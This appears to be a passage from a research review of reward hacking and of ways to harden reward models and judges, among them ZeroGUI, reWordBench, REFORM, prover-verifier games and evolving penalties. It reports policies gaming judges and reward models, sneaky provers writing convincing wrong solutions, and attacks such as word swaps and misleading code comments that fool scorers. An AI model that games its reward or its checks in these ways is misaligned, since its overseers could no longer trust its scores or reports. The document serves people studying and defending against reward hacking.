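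*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained desktop and phone agents by GRPO, with a vision-language model judging which runs had succeeded. Yang and colleagues found that false positives did more harm than false negatives, as Huang and colleagues had in games. When the judge wrongly accepts a 15-step run, GRPO reinforces all 15 actions, including the ones that made the run fail. Yang and colleagues showed the judge every screenshot, hid what the agent had written about its own progress, and asked for several verdicts. In the strictest version, a run earned a reward only if all the verdicts were positive.

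If a judge has a 30% chance of passing a certain failed run, four independent votes all pass it 0.8% of the time. Requiring all four votes also means that a successful run with a 90% chance of getting each vote passes only 66% of the time, which is acceptable if false positives are the greater danger. However, the votes all come from one model, so they will all be wrong about an image that it always misreads. Hiding the agent's messages also leaves some of its writing visible, because text it types into a window appears in the screenshots.

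On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this training raised one agent's success rate by 14% and another's by 63%, relative to their starting rates. OSWorld's own scripts measured the gains, so the agents had learned to complete more tasks, not just to get higher scores from the judge. The final scores don't show whether false positives became more common during training.

Confidence and votes cannot reveal a setting that no screenshot shows, so several systems from 2026 let the judge gather evidence from the computer itself. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the judge starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are not enough to decide, it goes back through earlier screenshots, and if those are not enough either, it queries the computer directly, for example about a file's attributes. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge lists the checks that would establish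 success, and a probe runs the unresolved ones on the live machine and reports back.

*OS-Themis* (2026) uses only the recorded run but breaks the task into milestones. A reviewer checks for milestones that are missing or too lenient before a final judge decides. The design is meant to reduce false positives.

Judges don't always use the evidence they can access. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that had to check whether a video player was in full-screen mode. It saw playback controls in a screenshot and failed the run without querying the window's size. In another case, a user wanted the Chrome browser to warn of every unsafe website. The agent changed the right group of settings but chose the wrong level of protection, and the judge passed the run.

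These errors were measured on finished runs, so they don't show how such a judge would fare against an agent trained for thousands of steps on its verdicts. The model trained in *VeriCUA* is the judge, which is rewarded for correct verdicts and for its use of the probe. An agent in training would also have worked on the same machine that the probe inspects, so it could learn to leave behind whatever the probe usually checks. Quinn and colleagues also point out that some checks in live systems, such as issuing a refund to see whether it goes through, are actions that nobody should take merely to grade an agent.

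The remaining remedy is to retrain the reward model on the current policy's behavior. Guo and colleagues combined this with their threshold, so the effects of the two can't be separated in their results. They fine-tuned the judge on the robot's first round of real attempts, which people had marked as successes or failures. The same data also corrected the video model. After training on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that really failed. Training on the robot's own attempts as well reduced this to 1 of 20. The researchers did not retrain the judge for the second round, although the robot's success rate had risen from 46% to 74% by then, so the judge was grading a different mix of attempts from the one it was trained on.

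## Reward models retrained on their own errors

The usual way to repair a reward model is to collect responses that fooled it, label them correctly and retrain it on them. The retrained model nearly always rejects those responses, but it is harder to find out whether it will reject new ones meant to fool it. Most published defences for image classifiers passed their inventors' tests but were later broken by attackers who had studied them. A good test of a repaired reward model therefore includes a new attack by someone who knows about the repair, and a training run in which a policy can find new ways to fool the model. It also checks how the model scores ordinary responses, because a model that scores everything low is useless even though it is hard to fool.

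Earlier repairs met these standards unevenly. The Adv-RM paper reran only its own attack, and the Master-RM paper used a static test. The hardened maths judge held up in training, but a new search could still find inputs that fooled it.

### Similar scores for paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. None of the changes should affect which response is better. Some reworded the text or added typos, and others changed only spacing or layout. Paraphrasing cut the accuracy of one leading reward model with 8 billion parameters from 91% to 75%. Among seven reward models of the same type, the one that ranked first on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

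Some of the largest drops in accuracy came on Python problems, when Wu and colleagues put the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. All ten models tested lost at least 35 percentage points, and eight did worse than chance. When both programs carried the comment "bad", nine of the ten lost less than ten points, so the added comments alone don't explain the large drops. A policy could learn to write comments like these, but it could not exploit some of the other weaknesses, such as a drop in accuracy when the prompt is in a simple cipher, because it doesn't write the prompt.

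For the repair, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response $y$ in the training data as $\tilde y$. They then trained a reward model to match the human score $s$ and to give both versions similar scores, by minimising

$$(R(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y))^2,\qquad \alpha=10.$$

A simpler method is to treat the paraphrase as one more response with score $s$. Suppose people gave a response 3 points, and the model gives it 3.4 and its paraphrase 2.6. The simpler method's loss is $0.16+0.16=0.32$, the same as if the model gave both versions 3.4. The new rule's loss is 6.56 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so it penalizes differences between the two scores much more heavily.

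| Type of prompt | Ordinary training, original → altered | Paraphrase rule, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The rule made the model more robust to changes it had not seen in training, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On safety prompts, the repaired model was less accurate than the original even on the altered text.

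Wu and colleagues chose the 28 changes in advance, and they expect that attacks tuned to a particular model would do more damage. They used the repaired model to pick the best of 64 responses and also fine-tuned a model on such picks, but they did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The results beat those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, as judged by Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases.

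Consistency is also a weaker requirement than correctness. If a reward model overrates a worthless response and its paraphrase by the same amount, the second term of the loss is zero.

### Bad answers steered toward high scores

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for the errors of one particular reward model and train on what they find. Their method, REFORM, gets around the need for human labels by controlling who writes the response. They train one policy on the usual preferences and another on the same data with every preference reversed, so that it writes bad responses. The reward model then steers the bad policy toward bad responses that score well. At each position $i$, the search considers the policy's five most probable next tokens and picks the token $v$ that maximises

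$$R(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{bad}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The second term keeps the response readable. The reward model has to score unfinished text here, which it never learned to do, but earlier work had found this a workable shortcut. A matching search steers the good policy toward good responses that score badly.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran both searches on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. They kept the responses that reversed the model's ranking, paired each with the original response it should have ranked above or below, and retrained from scratch on the old and new pairs. For one dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. RRM, the method that adds random responses from other prompts, used 340,296 pairs.

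Retraining from scratch preserved most of the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the original model ranked 68.75% of these pairs correctly and the retrained one 67.01%, a difference of about nine pairs in a test set of 512. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the original model on the new pairs, accuracy fell to 51.5%, about the level of guessing. An extra term meant to preserve the model's internal representations raised it only to 52.3%.

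*HARVE* avoids this danger by not training at all. A reward model's score is the product $w^\top h$ of a fixed vector $w$ and the model's internal state $h$. From pairs of good and hacked responses, HARVE finds the directions in which hacking moves $h$, and deletes them from $w$:

$$w'=w-UU^\top w,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. Moving $h$ along them then no longer changes the score. The edit beat fine-tuning across eight reward models and preserved their general ability. It needs examples of each kind of hack, however, and anything useful that lies along the same directions goes too.

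Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM's repaired reward model with a less demanding method than the original guided search, which they did not repeat. They padded, repeated, misspelled or capitalised parts of the test responses. The repaired model's accuracy fell less on average than the original model's, though slightly more under capitalisation. Policies trained with the repaired model by PPO and by Direct Preference Optimization were about as readable as before, and Google's Gemini judged them slightly less harmful. The PPO run stopped early, before the stage when overoptimisation usually appears.

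REFORM clearly outperformed random edits at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, but not at finding bad responses that the model overrated. Overrated responses are more dangerous because a policy exploits them. With ten candidate tokens instead of five, REFORM found more overrated responses, but they were less readable.

The labels can also cause problems. In one published example, the reward model gave 6.0 to a misspelled answer labeled "bad" and 3.4 to the preferred response, but both complied with a request for help stealing personal data. Training the model to rank the preferred response higher would do little for safety.

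### Each kind of training and the attacks it stops

Tamber and colleagues attacked repaired models much harder. They group reward models with retrievers, which search engines use to find passages for a query, and rerankers, which sort those passages. All three score texts and fail in the same way, when a worse text outscores a better one. This gives every attack a clear criterion for success without requiring a definition of harm or quality.

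For most of their repairs, Tamber and colleagues altered each training response $y$ once to get $\tilde y$, and added a penalty

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;R(x,\tilde y)-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

with an adjustable weight $w$. It applies only when the alteration raises the score. A reward model may therefore mark damaged text down, which the paraphrase rule would discourage. Another repair borrowed projected gradient descent from image research and shifted the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, since the tokens themselves can't change gradually.

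They then ran new searches against each repaired model. An attack edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates per step, until the response outscored the preferred one. The table gives success rates against reward models with 3 billion parameters. The last attack counts as a success if inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score.

| Training | Typos and shuffled words | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
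|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Typos and shuffled words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Shifted token vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

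Training on paraphrases, which resembles Wu's repair, gave almost no protection against a sustained search. The combined training worked best overall but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points. Hardly anything stopped the plausible word swaps, in which a language model suggests replacements that fit the context. The combined training only raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. This is the most worrying result in the table because the swaps leave the text more readable than the other edits do, and a policy normally writes readable text.

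Training a model to resist one attack sometimes made it more vulnerable to another. Training a reranker on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but typos then succeeded slightly more often, and the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%.

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the combined reward models, the policies stayed closer to their starting points. A Gemini judge preferred the larger policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model in 46% of comparisons and the reverse in 40 to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking. The evidence is indirect, since they did not track a gold score during training. The ordinary reward model also had not caused a severe failure that the combined models could prevent, as the policy trained with it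 still beat the untrained model by 55.5% to 39.2% at the lower KL penalty.

### A misleading prover and a small verifier

An older OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), repeated attack and retraining for several rounds. It used primary-school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. A large prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely they were to be correct. The prover was prompted to be either helpful or "sneaky", which meant writing a wrong solution that the verifier would accept.

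Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its batch. The prover's reward was

$$r=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role},\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not},\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover therefore gained most from a convincing wrong solution and lost by writing a convincing correct one. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues started again from the same initial weights and trained a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far. Half of each prover's solutions were correct and half wrong, so the verifier couldn't succeed just by recognising a prover's style.

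Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with newly trained provers that either had only the sneaky task or simply maximised the verifier's score. After one round of retraining, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood three such attacks, none of which found an exploit within 8,000 steps. Two of the attacks could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the fourth round. Verifiers also got better at picking correct solutions from a mixed set. The results against new provers are among the best in this literature for a renewed attack, though Kirchner and colleagues note that they did not try standard attacks from outside the game.

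Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a model like itself. People could still easily check the helpful prover's solutions within 45 seconds, but that prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers.

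The game requires known answers, both to label solutions for the verifier and to check that a sneaky solution is wrong. Without that check, a convincing correct solution would count as a successful attack, and training the verifier to reject it would make the verifier worse.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a self-play experiment in which models trained on a judge's verdicts without known answers. The experiment used the same kind of school maths and suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from about 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed low. A control run that rewarded exact matches with the known answers showed no such inflation. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so if a policy is right 95% of the time, its pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

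*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and instead has two copies of the policy argue before a weaker judge. Both copies' attempts train the same weights. This gives the policy an incentive to point out errors that the judge would miss, but it leaves the judge as exploitable as before.

### Updating the judge along with the policy

Kirchner's verifier stayed fixed during each round, so the prover had thousands of steps to find a weakness. Several projects from the second half of 2026 update the reward as the policy trains. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward comes from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's responses using eight features of the text. When the discriminator was frozen, the policy exploited response length. Refitting it during training let the reward adapt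 without causing instability, but whether the responses improved depended on the features chosen. *CoRe* (2026) trains a video generator and keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's latest samples, because training against a fixed reward model led to reward hacking that earlier remedies delayed but did not prevent.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, apply this to reasoning models. Their judge sees a question and an answer, and estimates the probability $D$ that the answer comes from a set of reference answers rather than from the policy. That probability is the policy's whole reward. If the judge sees equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible estimate is

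$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\pi(y|x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the answer among the references and $\pi$ its probability under the policy. If an answer has a probability of 10% in both, it earns 0.5. If the policy starts giving it 40% of the time, it earns 0.2. A blank answer, which no reference contains, earns nothing. An exploit therefore loses its value as the policy uses it more, provided the judge keeps up.

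The judge has to keep up with the policy without getting too far ahead of it, and both are difficult. If the judge spots every generated answer, it gives them all a reward near zero, and the policy has little to learn from. Bou and colleagues skipped the judge's updates whenever its recent accuracy passed a threshold. In their last experiment, they also smoothed changes in the judge's weights and mixed old responses into its training so that it would still detect tricks the policy had given up.

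They tested the method on multiplication, small programming problems and chemical formulas, where they knew the right answers but showed them to the judge only as references. With a capable enough judge and enough training, the method matched training on exact correctness. On the programming problems, this took a 32-billion-parameter judge and 4,000 training steps, more steps than in the runs with the exact reward. An earlier method that used one model as both policy and judge had remained less accurate than training with exact rewards.

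The method also wrote abstracts for research grants from their titles. Scientists found these harder to tell from real abstracts than those written by leading language models. But the judge only learns to recognise what resembles the references, so it can miss that an abstract that looks like a funded proposal describes research that makes no sense. And once the policy matches the references, every answer scores 0.5, so the reward no longer helps the policy improve. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) avoids part of this problem by combining a discriminator with a correctness check, which limits it to tasks where such a check exists.

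### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model's weights alone and correct its score from outside. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may add one to a list of penalties. A smaller judge then checks every response against the list, and the reward becomes

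$$r_t(x,y)=R(x,y)-0.5\,n_t(x,y),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of current penalties that the response triggers. Penalties that no sampled response triggers drop off the list.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on two tasks, and used outside benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Benchmark score | Reward model alone, best → final | With penalties, best → final |
|---|---|---|
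| Clinical counselling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Without penalties, the counselling policy eventually opened about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost every story from the writing policy contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced such habits but did not eliminate the most common ones, and scores still slipped a little from their peaks. The system can act only after a habit has appeared. Even with penalties in use, "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered it, and by then the policy had already earned reward for it. The system adds a judge call for each of about 100,000 responses, plus the large model's reading, which runs in the background.

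Baldo and colleagues then tried the usual fix, retraining the reward model on the habits that the penalties had identified. A policy trained against the retrained model alone still learned to reward hack. Adding live penalties to the retrained model again gave better results, which suggests that the policy had started exploiting faults that the first list of habits did not cover.
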